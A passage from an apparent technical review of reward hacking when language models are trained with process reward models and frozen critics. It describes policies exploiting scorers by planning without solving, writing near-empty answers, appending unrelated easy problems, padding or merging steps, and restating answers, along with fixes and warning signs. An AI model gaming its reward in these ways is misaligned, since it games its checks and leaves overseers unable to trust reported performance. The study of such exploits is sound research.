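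If a solution has $n$ steps with scores $r_1, \dots, r_n$, and step $w$ has the lowest score, the return from step $t$ is

$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

Every step up to and including the worst one receives the worst score, and later steps receive nothing. In practice, PURE approximates this by replacing each score with a weighted one:

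$$r_i^* = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

The main experiments use $T = 0.1$, which gives the lowest scores nearly all the weight. The algorithm can then add up the weighted scores as usual. Because the weights sum to 1, a solution's total can never exceed its highest single score, however many steps the policy writes.

Cheng and colleagues built their process reward model from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model for mathematics. They trained it on PRM800K to classify steps as correct or incorrect, adjusting only a new output layer at first and then the whole model. The reward model performed well on standard tests. It scored 57.5 on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first error in a solution; the previous best was 56.5. When it was used to choose among 1,024 solutions to each MATH problem, accuracy was 62.6%, versus 57.4% for taking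 the most common answer.

The table compares the two kinds of return for a failed solution from training, where the problem was to rotate a complex number. The values exclude the baseline and the KL penalty.

| Step | Content | Score | Summed return | Worst-step return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planning | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.70 |
| 2 | Planning | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.70 |
| 3 | Planning | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.70 |
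| 4 | Correct solution step | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.70 |
| 5 | Wrong solution step | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.70 |
| 6 | Correct solution step | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.70 |
| 7 | Wrong solution step | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.70 |
| 8 | Wrong solution step | −0.22 | −0.54 | 0 |
| 9 | Wrong solution step | −0.32 | −0.32 | 0 |

The summed return makes all three planning steps more likely and every later step less likely, even the correct ones. Repeating this update teaches the policy to plan without solving anything. The worst-step return makes the first seven steps less likely, which is closer to the effect a verifier's reward would have on a wrong answer.

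Cheng and colleagues trained three policies on about 8,000 MATH problems, using rewards from a verifier, the process reward model or both. When they combined the two, the verifier had the true answers to only a tenth of the problems. These are the results for the policy that started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with accuracy averaged over five benchmarks:

| Reward | Course of training | Average accuracy |
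|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | | 39.5% |
| Summed step scores | Collapse at step 25 | About 30% at step 80 |
| Summed step scores, true labels on a tenth | Collapse at step 25 | About 30% at step 80 |
| Worst-step score | Exploitation at step 270 | 49.3% at best checkpoint |
| Worst-step score, true labels on a tenth | Stable | 53.3% at best checkpoint |
| Verifier on every problem | Stable | 48.3% at best checkpoint |

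In the run trained only on worst-step scores, the score from the verifier, which was used only for monitoring, fell sharply at step 270 while the process score rose. Every run that relied solely on the process reward model ended with the policy exploiting it. The 49.3% figure comes from an earlier checkpoint, and choosing it required benchmark results with true answers.

Runs that used step scores took about 30% as many training steps as the verifier-only run to reach the same accuracy on a MATH test set.

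The 53.3% average overstates the benefit of adding true labels. Nearly all of the improvement comes from one benchmark, AMC23, where accuracy was 82.5% with the combined reward and 60.0% with either reward alone. Across the other four benchmarks, all three set-ups averaged between 45.3% and 46.0%. In these runs, the true labels helped more clearly by keeping training stable.

### What the policies wrote instead of solutions

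Cheng and colleagues observed three exploits, each with a different cause.

**Planning without solving** appeared when the reward was the sum of the step scores. When asked to compute a sum of trigonometric terms, the policy described seven steps, such as which identities to apply, but never calculated anything. The process reward model gave planning steps high scores, and summing the scores widened their advantage over calculations that might go wrong.

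**Writing the whole solution as one step** came from a badly chosen baseline. An alternative version of PURE subtracted the average step reward of the other responses at every step. If two solutions each have a total process reward of 0.8 and the average step in the other responses earns 0.1, a one-step solution starts with an advantage of 0.7, but a ten-step solution starts with −0.2. The policy learned to stop leaving blank lines, so the software treated its whole answer as a single step. This exploit would work even with accurate scores, because the fault lies in the advantage calculation. The final version of PURE avoids it by using a baseline that does not depend on the number of steps.

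**Writing almost nothing** was the most common exploit when the process reward model was the only source of reward. The policy replied "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or left the answer empty. The process reward model scores each step from the problem and the text so far, so its score cannot reflect whether more text will follow. Cheng and colleagues consider this exploit inevitable with models of this design. They suggest adding true labels or using a scorer that writes out its judgement. They also recommend retraining the scorer as the policy changes, as the PRIME method already does.

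True labels did not always keep training stable. In another run, Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the process rewards but kept the true labels on a tenth of the problems. At step 361, the policy began producing long, repetitive solutions that the verifier marked as correct, and training collapsed four steps later. Giving these solutions no reward did not help much, because the policy learned to repeat itself in different words, which the repetition detector missed.

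### Is summation the main cause?

The PURE experiments are good evidence that summing step scores speeds up exploitation. With the same scorer, exploitation appeared at about training step 25 with summed scores and training step 270 with worst-step scores. The results of Gao, Xu and colleagues also support this, since even a true reward on every problem could not offset the summed scores. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) repeats the explanation that a few high-scoring steps can compensate for incorrect ones.

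But worst-step scoring encourages a different exploit, which is to stop before the difficult part. If the failed solution in the table had stopped after its three planning steps, its total would have risen only from 2.54 to 2.71, but its worst score would have risen from −0.70 to 0.75. This much larger gain from stopping early fits the near-empty answers that ended the PURE runs.

Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) found in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* that worst-step scoring doesn't reliably delay exploitation. They used PURE's code and the same three starting policies, but compared two new process reward models, one supervised and one unsupervised. Both started from a general language model with 14 billion parameters and learned from the solutions in PRM800K. The supervised model also used the dataset's human labels.

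The unsupervised process reward model was trained without labels or true answers. Its training signal came from the original language model, which took as input about 13 solutions at a time, with a plus or minus sign after each step. The probabilities the language model gave to these signs measured how plausible each proposed location of the first error was. The process reward model then learned, by reinforcement learning, to choose the most plausible locations.

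The table shows when exploitation began in runs of up to 532 steps that relied only on worst-step scores.

| Starting policy | Supervised scorer | Unsupervised scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Within 50 steps | No sign of exploitation |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | After several hundred steps | No sign of exploitation |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Around step 30 | Around step 100 |

For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the supervised scorer failed almost as early as summed scores had in the PURE experiments. Adding true labels on a tenth of the problems did not reliably delay exploitation, and with the smallest policy it began earlier. The learning rate was twice the rate Cheng and colleagues used for runs without true labels, which may explain some of the difference. But both groups used the same rate for runs with true labels, and in those runs PURE stayed stable while the new supervised scorer still failed. The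 scorer is a likelier explanation, although the maximum response length also differed.

The two scorers also led to different exploits. With the supervised scorer, policies ended up writing empty or very short answers, which scored about 0.65. With the unsupervised scorer, Qwen2.5-7B wrote one correct opening step and stopped. For an equation with an absolute value, it noted the two possible cases and scored 0.99 without solving either.

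Gadetsky and colleagues then trained another scorer by supervised learning on labels produced by the unsupervised one. The policy stopped giving near-empty answers and instead wrote a complete solution as one long step. The labels therefore seem to influence the type of exploit more than the training method does, though it is still unclear why.

The unsupervised scorer resisted exploitation despite detecting errors less accurately than the PURE scorer, averaging about 48 on ProcessBench compared with 57.5. As with the judges that score whole answers, accuracy on a fixed test poorly predicted how much optimisation a scorer could withstand.

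In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) give further evidence that policies can exploit these reward models even when the step scores are not added up. They trained a small policy against two open process reward models, using the score of either the last or the worst step as the reward for the whole solution. With both models, the policy reached high scores while solving almost no problems. One policy wrote elaborate but flawed reasoning, and the other wrote almost nothing of substance. The problems were very hard for a policy of this size, so the results show that scores could rise a long way without better answers, but not how much ability training destroyed.

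### Scorers that judge steps but give one verdict

*ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) trained three scorers from the same 14-billion-parameter language model. The outcome scorer writes only a final yes-or-no verdict on the solution. The two process scorers judge each step before giving the verdict, and one of them also explains each judgement. To produce the training labels, a larger model checked each solution 16 times without seeing the true answer, and a majority vote decided whether each step was labelled correct.

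In the runs that are easiest to compare, the final verdict was the policy's only reward, with no checks on the solution's format. With each of the two process scorers, the training reward reached 1.0 within 50 to 100 steps. With the outcome scorer, training went smoothly until about step 400 and then collapsed. In all three cases, accuracy on competition problems fell to near zero.

The policy learned to attempt the problem it was given and then add an unrelated problem that it could solve. On a question about walking speed, it gave a wrong answer and then multiplied a small matrix by −1/2. The scorer awarded 1.0, apparently because it judged the added problem. Having the scorer write out a judgement, one of the remedies suggested in the PURE study, was therefore not enough by itself to prevent exploitation.

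Rahman and colleagues blocked this exploit by requiring exactly one marked answer with nothing after it. The scorer that explained its judgements, which had failed within 100 steps before this check was added, then trained the best policy. That policy averaged 47.4% on six benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for a policy trained on true answers.

Other runs included the step judgements in the reward, and the policy learned to write more steps. One reward was weighted 40% on the share of steps judged correct and 60% on the final verdict. At training step 80, the policy solved a problem about number bases in 19 steps. At training step 270, it took 39 steps to reach the same answer, splitting simple arithmetic into several parts. If the scorer marks one step wrong in each version, the longer solution earns only 0.01 more. But normalisation can magnify this difference when all the responses to a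 problem receive the same verdict.

Another reward had the opposite effect, and the policy learned to put its whole solution into one step. The reward gave each correct step $1/K$ in a solution with $K$ steps, so a fully correct solution always earned 1 in total. Rahman and colleagues attribute the one-step solutions to the division by $K$, but the baseline also matters. The algorithm subtracts the average step reward $\mu$ at every step, which leaves a fully correct solution with a total of $1 - K\mu$ before rescaling. If $\mu$ is 0.1, that total is 0.9 for a solution with one step and 0 for a solution with ten. The PURE baseline that led to one-step answers had the same flaw.

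A third method applied a positive advantage only to steps judged correct and a negative one only to steps judged wrong. Without a penalty on the number of steps, solutions kept getting longer. The scorer marked few steps as wrong in very long solutions, so most steps in a solution with a favourable verdict kept their positive advantage.

### Is scoring every step the problem?

Dense rewards give the policy feedback at many points in an output. Most of these comparisons cannot show whether dense rewards are easier to exploit than a single reward at the end, because something else also changed or the density did not change at all.

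| Comparison | When exploitation appeared | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Gao, Xu and colleagues: process or outcome scorer | Only with the process scorer | Number of rewards, scorer and labels |
| Cheng and colleagues: summed or worst-step scores | Step 25 or step 270 | Number of rewards that matter and their maximum total |
| Gadetsky and colleagues: supervised or unsupervised scorer, Qwen2.5-7B | Step 30 or step 100 | Labels and training method of the scorer |
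| Rahman and colleagues: process or outcome scorer | Steps 50–100 or step 400 | What the scorer writes before its verdict |

All three scorers in the ScalePRM comparison gave one reward per solution, so the comparison is not evidence against dense rewards. The step judgements may have made the scorer easier to mislead, for instance because a run of correct steps in the appended problem made a favourable verdict more likely, but the experiment does not test this explanation.

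The PURE comparison is the most informative because it keeps the scorer fixed. Worst-step scoring makes the reward less dense, since the weights leave little reward on any step except the lowest-scoring ones. It also stops the total reward from growing with the number of steps. The Delta method of Gao, Xu and colleagues helps separate these two effects because it rewards almost every step but keeps the total bounded, and training with it was stable. An unbounded total therefore explains the early collapses better than density does, although Delta also had a verifier's reward on every problem. None of the four comparisons tests this directly, which would require using one scorer and giving the same total reward either step by step or all at the end. Such a test would also matter for value critics, some of which score every token.

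Process reward models may also be noisier than outcome reward models. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) report in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* that process reward models are often better at choosing among finished solutions, but that their advantage in reinforcement learning is less clear. They suggest that the scores may be less reliable because step labels are scarce. If so, better labels could help, and the policy could still be rewarded at every step.

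Another option is to use step rewards only early in training. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) trained a video-editing agent with a process reward for each turn. With a fixed weight on this reward, the process score kept rising after update 30 while the outcome score fell. The agent kept calling tools to gather evidence but often stopped before committing to a result. Reducing the weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 lessened the problem. The agent then scored 0.568 on the first three types of task, barely above the 0.559 it reached when trained with the outcome reward alone.

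## A frozen token-level critic used as the only reward

Training a process reward model requires labels on steps, or some substitute for them. A critic gives an estimate at every token but can be trained using only labels for whether finished answers were right. Li and colleagues trained a critic this way, froze it and used it as the only source of reward in a method they call Reward-Free Policy Optimization. It is "reward-free" in that no outside reward enters this stage of training.

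The method rewards the policy once per response, using the critic's estimate at the last token. The estimates at earlier tokens serve only as a baseline, and because $\lambda = 1$, errors in them don't bias the policy gradient. The policy can therefore exploit the critic only through the last-token estimate.

### Training the critic

Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base, an open language model with 4 billion parameters, on 45,000 worked solutions. They then ran ordinary PPO for 800 steps on about 17,000 maths problems. A verifier supplied the reward, and the critic learned alongside the policy from a total of 563,200 verified responses.

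Li and colleagues measured the critic's progress by its explained variance, the share of the variation in results that its estimates account for. This rose from −32, far worse than guessing the average every time, to about 0.55. Across nine saved versions of the critic, explained variance correlated at 0.91 with how well the critic ranked attempts at the same problem, so it is an easily computed sign of when a critic is ready.

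The next stage combined the policy from step 700 with the critic from step 800. The critic had already learned from 100 further steps of the same policy's improvement, so this was an easier test than most frozen critics would face. The later runs probably also used the same problems, in which case the critic had seen verified attempts at most of them.

### Ranking problems and ranking attempts

The frozen critic had an AUC of 0.96 on responses from the later policy, meaning that it scored a random correct response above a random incorrect one 96% of the time. But a critic that only recognised easy problems would also do well on this measure. A critic used as a reward has to rank correct attempts above incorrect ones at the same problem, and on that narrower test the AUC was 0.84. Ranking shorter attempts higher gave 0.58.

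Li and colleagues also scored unfinished text, by cutting 1,024 responses at various lengths and comparing the critic's estimates with the eventual results.

| Tokens read | AUC, all responses | AUC, same problem | Share of score variation that is between problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.958 | 0.526 | 99.6% |
| 1,024 | 0.967 | 0.600 | 98.2% |
| 2,048 | 0.967 | 0.647 | 95.5% |
| 3,072 | 0.969 | 0.735 | 92.4% |
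| 4,096 | 0.976 | 0.836 | 90.5% |
| 5,120 | 0.979 | 0.843 | 90.4% |

After 256 tokens, the critic's scores reflected how hard the problem was but contained almost no information about the attempt. Its ranking of attempts became useful only after several thousand tokens. By 4,096 tokens, 62% of the responses had finished, so its input often included the final answer, but the AUC was also 0.84 among the responses still running. The same-problem figures come from few problems. Only 46 had both right and wrong attempts, and only 30 of those still had unfinished attempts to compare at 4,096 tokens.

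### The bias against length

The critic gave longer responses lower scores. Its average score fell from 0.88 among the shortest tenth of responses to 0.13 among those that reached the length limit. Much of this drop is legitimate, because accuracy fell too, from 92% to 14%. But the score also fell with length among correct responses, from 0.92 to 0.61, and among incorrect ones, from 0.37 to 0.17. For attempts at the same problem with the same result, score and length had a correlation of −0.43. A policy could therefore raise its score by writing shorter responses, without being right more often.

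When Li and colleagues used the raw score as the reward, the policy did this. Responses became 73% shorter within 100 steps. The average score started 0.19 above the true share of correct answers and ended 0.70 above it. Validation accuracy had fallen 17 points by step 100 and 32 points by step 230. This run used an earlier policy and critic and a higher length limit. With the final policy and critic, training on the raw score shortened responses by 35% in 87 steps.

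### Correcting the score for length

The obvious remedy is to subtract the bias. Li and colleagues divided responses into ten groups by length. In each group, they measured how far the correct responses scored above or below the average for all correct responses, and did the same for the incorrect ones. They then averaged the two differences to get an offset $b(\ell)$ for each length $\ell$. Comparing correct responses only with other correct ones preserves the legitimate part of the trend.

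Four runs used the corrected score $v - b(\ell)$ directly as the reward, where $v$ is the critic's final estimate. They differed in how much of the correction they applied. "Strength" in the table is the typical spread of the correction among eight attempts at one problem, as a percentage of the score gap between right and wrong attempts. Accuracy is measured over eight attempts at each of the 30 problems in the AIME 2026 competition.

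| Strength of correction | Steps | Change in response length | Peak accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87 | −35.2% | 23.8% | 17.1% |
| 16% | 141 | −4.2% | 24.2% | 22.1% |
| 34% | 220 | +12.8% | 25.4% | 19.6% |
| 56% | 257 | +33.6% | 29.2% | 16.2% |

The starting policy scored 21.2%, and PPO with the verifier's reward, which is based on true answers, peaked at 25.0%. The strongest correction briefly exceeded that peak, then fell well below the starting policy's score.

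The size of that lead is uncertain. A score of 29.2% is 70 correct answers out of 240, compared with 60 for the verifier run, and each figure is the best of many evaluations of a single run. After Li and colleagues adjusted for picking the best evaluation, the peak fell to 25.7%, still above the 21.4% to 22.7% for the pass-or-fail runs described below. Another run at the same strength, which computed advantages by comparing responses within a group, peaked at 28.3% and ended at 15.8%. Both the gain and the collapse therefore seem real.

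The correction created a new incentive to write longer responses. The full correction raises the reward for the longest group by 0.24 relative to the shortest. The average score gap between right and wrong attempts at the same problem was 0.26, so the policy could gain nearly as much from length as from being right. A single correction curve also can't remove the length bias from both correct and incorrect responses. With a similar correction, longer correct responses still scored lower than shorter correct ones, but longer incorrect responses now scored higher than shorter incorrect ones.

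Other attempts to remove a single bias have had the same problem. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) added a length penalty to a reward model's score while training a 3-billion-parameter policy. Responses became shorter, as intended, but the policy also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Neither side effect occurred without the penalty. Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no test on a fixed set of responses can distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the exploitation to another feature, even if the true rewards are known. Li and colleagues fitted their correction to responses from the starting policy, so its accuracy on those responses was weak evidence of how the policy would respond to it during training.

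### Turning the score into pass or fail

The version that held up converts the corrected score into a pass or a fail:

$$\hat{r} = \mathbb{1}\left[v - b(\ell) > \tau\right]$$

Li and colleagues fitted the correction and the cut-off $\tau$ on 512 verified responses from the starting policy. They chose $\tau$ so that the critic passed the same share of responses as the verifier, 53.5%. This gave $\tau = 0.5215$, and the critic and verifier agreed on 93.4% of the sample.

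The average scores given earlier show why a cut-off helps. With the raw score as reward, a short correct response gets 0.92 on average and a long one gets 0.61, a difference of 0.31. With a cut-off of 0.52, responses with these average scores both get 1. Incorrect responses average between 0.17 and 0.37, and scores in that range get 0. Changing the length now raises the reward only for responses close to the cut-off. Suppose a trick adds 0.1 to every score, and 3% of responses are within 0.1 below the cut-off. The continuous reward rises by 0.1 on average, and repeating the trick may raise it again. The pass-or-fail reward rises by 0.03 on average, and a response that has already passed gains nothing from further tricks.

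A cut-off without the length correction was not enough. In a run that passed every raw score above 0.6, responses shortened by 20% in 100 steps and accuracy gradually fell by 4 points. Long correct responses averaged 0.61, so many of them probably scored just below the cut-off, where shortening them would earn a pass. The cut-off also has to be set for each critic. The best raw-score cut-off ranged from 0.46 to 1.08 across the nine saved versions, because a critic can rank responses well even if its scores are not accurate probabilities.

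With both parts in place, three runs of 310 to 378 steps did not collapse, and response length stayed within 13% of its starting value. In *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models*, by contrast, the Game24 policy followed its frozen critic's slope and was solving none of its training puzzles by iteration 1,500. The table compares accuracy after 300 steps, with 16 attempts per problem. GPQA is a set of science questions, which none of the training covered.

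| Reward | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | AMC 2023 | GPQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 22.7% | 21.0% | 71.4% | 44.9% | 40.0% |
| Verifier | 25.2% | 21.7% | 73.6% | 46.6% | 41.8% |
| Verifier on half the responses, frozen critic on the rest | 22.7% | 21.2% | 72.8% | 48.5% | 41.3% |
| Frozen critic, pass or fail | 25.4% | 21.7% | 70.0% | 47.3% | 41.1% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the frozen critic performs on par with the verifier. The averages are close, but the starting policy had already been through 700 steps of PPO. Another 300 steps with the verifier added only 1.8 points, so a reward that produced no improvement would also have come within 1.8 points of the verifier. On the training problems, the verifier raised the share solved from 52.2% to 55.8%, while the frozen critic raised it from about 52% to between 53% and 54%. The experiment is good evidence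 that the frozen critic did no serious harm over 300 steps, but weaker evidence that it improves a policy as much as the verifier does.

The verifier run also differs from the others in that its critic kept learning. No run combined the verifier's reward on every response with a frozen critic as the baseline, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the reward from the effect of freezing the critic.

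All the runs used the same 4-billion-parameter model and trained only on mathematics. A larger model might not provide a better critic. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict the success of one fixed policy. The larger critics were hardly more accurate, and results at every size varied sharply with the random seed.

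### Why coarser rewards can be safer

*Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general argument for coarse rewards. Many prompts have several equally good answers, but a reward model with continuous scores almost always ranks one above another. Asked for a winner at Wimbledon in 2019, one popular reward model gave the men's singles champion −1.3 and one of the men's doubles champions −19.3. It gave a player who had won nothing that year −18.8, slightly more than the doubles champion. Training rewards the policy for score differences between equally good answers, even though those differences don't reflect quality.

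Their remedy is to give equal rewards to responses with similar scores. They run the reward model several times with a few of its connections randomly switched off, which shows how uncertain each score is, and group the responses whose scores are probably within a set distance of each other. Each response's reward is the rank of its group.

To test this, Viswanathan and colleagues built reward models with a known bias. In one, 80% of the training comparisons favoured following instructions and 20% favoured hedging words such as "possibly". A policy trained on its raw score improved at first, then filled its answers with hedges and became worse at the task. A policy trained on grouped scores hedged less and stayed good at the task. In 24 comparisons using existing reward models, grouping improved results by more than one standard deviation in 10 and never worsened them by that much.

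The position of the cut matters. A cut at the median passes half the responses, however many are right. For one reward model, this cut reduced the share of good-and-bad pairs separated correctly from 99% to 68%. Coarse rewards may also slow learning, since they discard real differences in quality along with false ones. The AIME results fit this trade-off, because training on the continuous score reached a higher peak than training on the pass-or-fail reward, but performance then fell.

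### False positives still accumulate

A cut-off limits what a response can gain from a small error, but a wrong response that passes gets the same reward as a correct one. In Li and colleagues' pass-or-fail runs, the share of responses that passed began 0.5 to 1.0 points above the share that were correct. By step 300, the gap was 4.5 to 5.4 points. The share of correct responses rose by only 1 to 2 points over the same period. Most of the increase in reward therefore did not come from more correct responses, so the policy was exploiting the critic, though slowly and mildly.

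Li and colleagues applied the critic to each run's own responses throughout training and found no significant trend in how well it ranked them, measured by AUC, in any run that stayed healthy. The best cut-off, however, ranged from 0.33 to 0.64, while the actual cut-off stayed at 0.52. Refitting the cut-off occasionally might therefore remove much of the drift, but it would require a few hundred new labels each time, and none of the runs tried it. Giving the verifier's reward to a random half of the responses limited the gap to 2.6 points on the half that the critic scored.

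It is unclear how far this could go in a longer run. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) studies pass-or-fail rewards when some passing outputs are wrong from the start. When half of them were wrong, correctness fell throughout training while the pass rate rose. When a tenth were wrong, both rose for as long as the experiment lasted. Li and colleagues' critic started close to the second case, with about 10% of passing responses wrong.

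Training with other pass-or-fail scorers has gone badly. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier errors, includes an experiment on competition maths in which the policy found outputs that a pass-or-fail judge wrongly accepted. Training collapsed in 5 of 10 runs, and 88% of the false positives were empty outputs. A cut-off does not protect against such outputs, because the scorer places them well within the accepted range.

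### Scoring responses that never finish

One advantage of a critic is that it can score unfinished responses. In the main runs, between 26% and 29% of training responses reached the limit of 5,120 tokens, and the critic scored them like any others. Li and colleagues then lowered the limit to 4,096 tokens, which left about half of the responses unfinished, and refitted the correction and cut-off. The critic run's accuracy during training, averaged over AIME 2026 and AMC 2023, was 47.6%, compared with 46.6% for a verifier run under the same limit and 48.3% for the verifier run with the higher limit. There was only one run of each kind, so the differences may be noise, but scoring unfinished responses did not visibly reduce accuracy.

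The method failed when responses were limited to 1,024 tokens. Only 0.7% of responses finished, and only 21% of those scoring above the usual cut-off were correct, compared with about 90% at limits of 5,120 tokens or more. During training, the share of problems the policy solved within the 1,024-token limit rose from 5.5% to 19.3%, but its accuracy with a limit of 12,288 tokens fell from 49.1% to 39.1%.

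Li and colleagues attribute the failure to responses unlike any the critic had learned from, but another of their tests suggests an additional cause. When they cut long responses to 1,024 tokens, 88% of those the critic scored above the cut-off were correct. Before any training, the text should be the same in both tests, because the policy has no information about the token limit. However, a response cut afterwards is still graded by the result of its full version, whereas one that stops at 1,024 tokens during generation has usually not reached an answer. The critic may have correctly predicted that these attempts would succeed with more tokens, but that prediction is no use as a reward when generation stops at the limit.

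The training run under this limit also used the raw score, which had failed at higher limits, and there was no verifier run for comparison. Some of the lost accuracy may come from training a policy to answer in very few tokens.

Freezing the critic yields modest savings once the resources used to train it are included. It shortened a training step from 582 to 421 seconds, which reduced 300 steps from 388 to 281 GPU-hours. Training the critic had taken about 940 GPU-hours, so a critic trained only for this purpose would save compute overall only after about nine such runs. Training it also used 563,200 verified responses, whereas 300 steps of PPO with the verifier use about 307,000. The PPO run that trained the critic also supplied the starting policy here, so the net savings are better than these figures suggest.

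### Which warning signs worked

The run with the strongest length correction is useful for testing ways to detect exploitation because it improved for 110 steps before declining. Li and colleagues inspected 256 training responses at each of several points.

| Measurement | Step 1 | Step 110 (peak) | Step 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times a response states its answer | 1.8 | 4.1 | 67.9 |
| Responses that never end their reasoning | 25% | 36% | 91% |
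| Average length in tokens | 3,812 | 4,556 | 5,107 |
| Policy entropy | 0.322 | 0.322 | 0.312 |
| Average raw score minus share correct | −0.04 | −0.06 | +0.05 |
| Accuracy on training problems | 43% | 53% | 50% |

The clearest sign of exploitation was that the policy kept restating its answer. The number of restatements correlated with validation accuracy at −0.87, compared with −0.51 for response length, and began to rise well before the gain disappeared. Counting restatements also requires no labels. The policy probably restated its answer because the reward favoured longer responses and restating is an easy way to lengthen one. A filter for copied text would have missed this, since word-for-word repetition never exceeded 1%.

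Entropy, which measures how varied the policy's choices are, hardly changed. It is a common check on training runs, and it did help detect a different problem, unstable optimisation. Li and colleagues reviewed 74 of their own runs and found that entropy collapsed or climbed out of control in 23 of the 29 that took several gradient steps per batch, but in only 8 of the 45 that took one. All 25 runs with one step per batch of 1,024 responses had stable entropy, including the ones whose accuracy fell as the policy exploited the critic. Stable entropy is therefore a sign of stable optimisation, but it is little evidence that the reward is sound.

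The average gap between score and accuracy was also uninformative in this run, never exceeding 0.075 in either direction. In the first raw-score run, it had reached 0.70, which was an obvious sign of a problem. The critic's AUC fell only from 0.968 to 0.932 as the policy almost stopped finishing its responses, and 0.932 would look excellent on its own. Accuracy on training problems stayed above its starting value.

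Restatement is not a general warning sign either. Li and colleagues identified it after the fact in a single run, and a policy that exploits a critic by writing less would not be expected to repeat itself. Validation on separate problems detected every failure in the study, but it requires true answers and detects a failure only after it has happened.

### Value flattening

A critic that ranks whole responses well may still be poor at locating where a response goes wrong. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared critics' estimates with measured success rates at 19 points within each of 64 responses. To measure the success rate at each point, the researchers had the policy complete the response between 128 and 256 times. The success rate often jumped or dropped sharply from one point to the next, while the critic's estimate barely moved. As PPO training went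 on, the critic became better at separating correct from incorrect responses, but its estimates varied less within each response, which the paper calls value flattening.

Part of their explanation is in the training loss. Every token in a response has the same target, the final result $R$. If $v_t$ is the estimate at token $t$ and $\bar{v}$ is the average estimate over the response, the response's average loss per token splits into two parts:

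$$\text{mean}_t\left[(v_t - R)^2\right] = (\bar{v} - R)^2 + \mathrm{Var}_t(v_t)$$

The second part is the variance of the estimates within the response, so training penalises any variation. For example, a wrong response might have a 90% chance of success during its first half and, after a mistake, a 10% chance for the rest. Estimating these chances correctly gives a loss of 0.41, while a constant estimate of 0.5 gives 0.25. With unlimited data this would not matter, because other responses with the same beginning would often succeed and pull the early estimates back up. But the training data seldom contains many responses with the same beginning, so the penalty can outweigh this correction.

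Li, Yan and colleagues also found that neighbouring tokens produce very similar updates, because their states share nearly all their text, and that these updates make the tokens' estimates more alike. Training the critic on only three or four well-spaced tokens per response reduced its error by 11% to 36%, depending on the position, and raised a 4-billion-parameter policy's average accuracy on maths benchmarks from 37.6% to 45.6%. Three tokens at random positions gave only 36.6%, so using fewer tokens was not enough by itself.

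Several other studies find the same weakness. In *TPPO*, a PPO critic correctly predicted whether the chance of success would rise or fall between two points 50.3% of the time early in training and 45.9% at the end. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. At one false claim in a solution, the true chance of success fell by 0.99 while the critic's estimate rose by 0.04. A redesigned critic, which adds up a contribution from each token, got the direction right 52.7% of the time, compared with 50.7% for a standard critic with the same loss. *VinePPO* (2024) found that, for most of training, a PPO critic was close to random guessing at picking the best of five possible next steps. In examples from *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a critic's estimate did not fall at the mistake that later led to a contradiction.

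A critic can do no better than chance on the tests of direction and still have an AUC of 0.84 for attempts at the same problem. Those tests compare two points in one attempt, whereas the AUC measures how well the critic ranks separate attempts after thousands of tokens, when many have finished.

Value flattening matters little when the critic's score is given once at the end. It would matter a great deal if the critic rewarded each step by the change in its estimate, or if a low $\lambda$ made the advantages depend on such changes. About half of the steps would then receive credit with the wrong sign, and the policy could learn to repeat any kind of step that reliably raised the estimate. Li and colleagues describe their critic's estimates as dense learning signals, but their experiments support only using them to score responses that are finished or nearly finished.

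Sampling completions from each step to measure its success rate, as the studies of flattening did, gives accurate step rewards but requires many extra tokens. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, used such measurements as rewards for a 1.5-billion-parameter policy. The policy did better than with ordinary GRPO for the same number of updates. But the extra completions made up 91% of all the tokens generated, and with an equal token budget the policy ended 14.3 points behind ordinary GRPO.

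## Frozen and refitted critics compared

Freezing the critic made exploitation much faster in the most closely matched comparison available. *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* trained the same policy on Game24 twice, starting from the same critic. By the end of training, the policy solved 0.5% of new puzzles when the critic was frozen and 57.5% when the researchers refitted it after every policy update.

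But refitting failed in several experiments, mostly when the critic could not predict outcomes well or fell behind the policy.

### The Game24 experiment

The policy is a language model with 105 million parameters that refines a whole answer at once instead of writing it token by token. It starts from random noise at every position, improves its guess over 64 steps and converts the final guess into tokens. Gradients from the verifier's reward can't pass back through that conversion to the policy's parameters, so the researchers train a critic to predict, from an intermediate state, whether the finished answer will be right.

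Each policy update runs the policy to a random step between 8 and 40, then differentiates through a single refinement. The state $s_k$ contains a noisy version of the answer, $z_k$, and the policy's latest guess at the finished answer, $x$. If $U$ is the critic's log-odds of success, the update follows

$$\nabla_\theta U(s_k) = \left[\eta_k\,\nabla_z U(s_k) + \nabla_x U(s_k)\right]\frac{\partial x}{\partial \theta}$$

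where $\eta_k$ is the weight of the guess in the noisy answer. The bracket contains the critic's slopes, and the last factor is the effect of the policy's parameters on the guess. The verifier's result does not appear in this formula, so true outcomes can affect the policy only by changing the critic. Apart from a small learning rate, nothing keeps the policy near its starting point.

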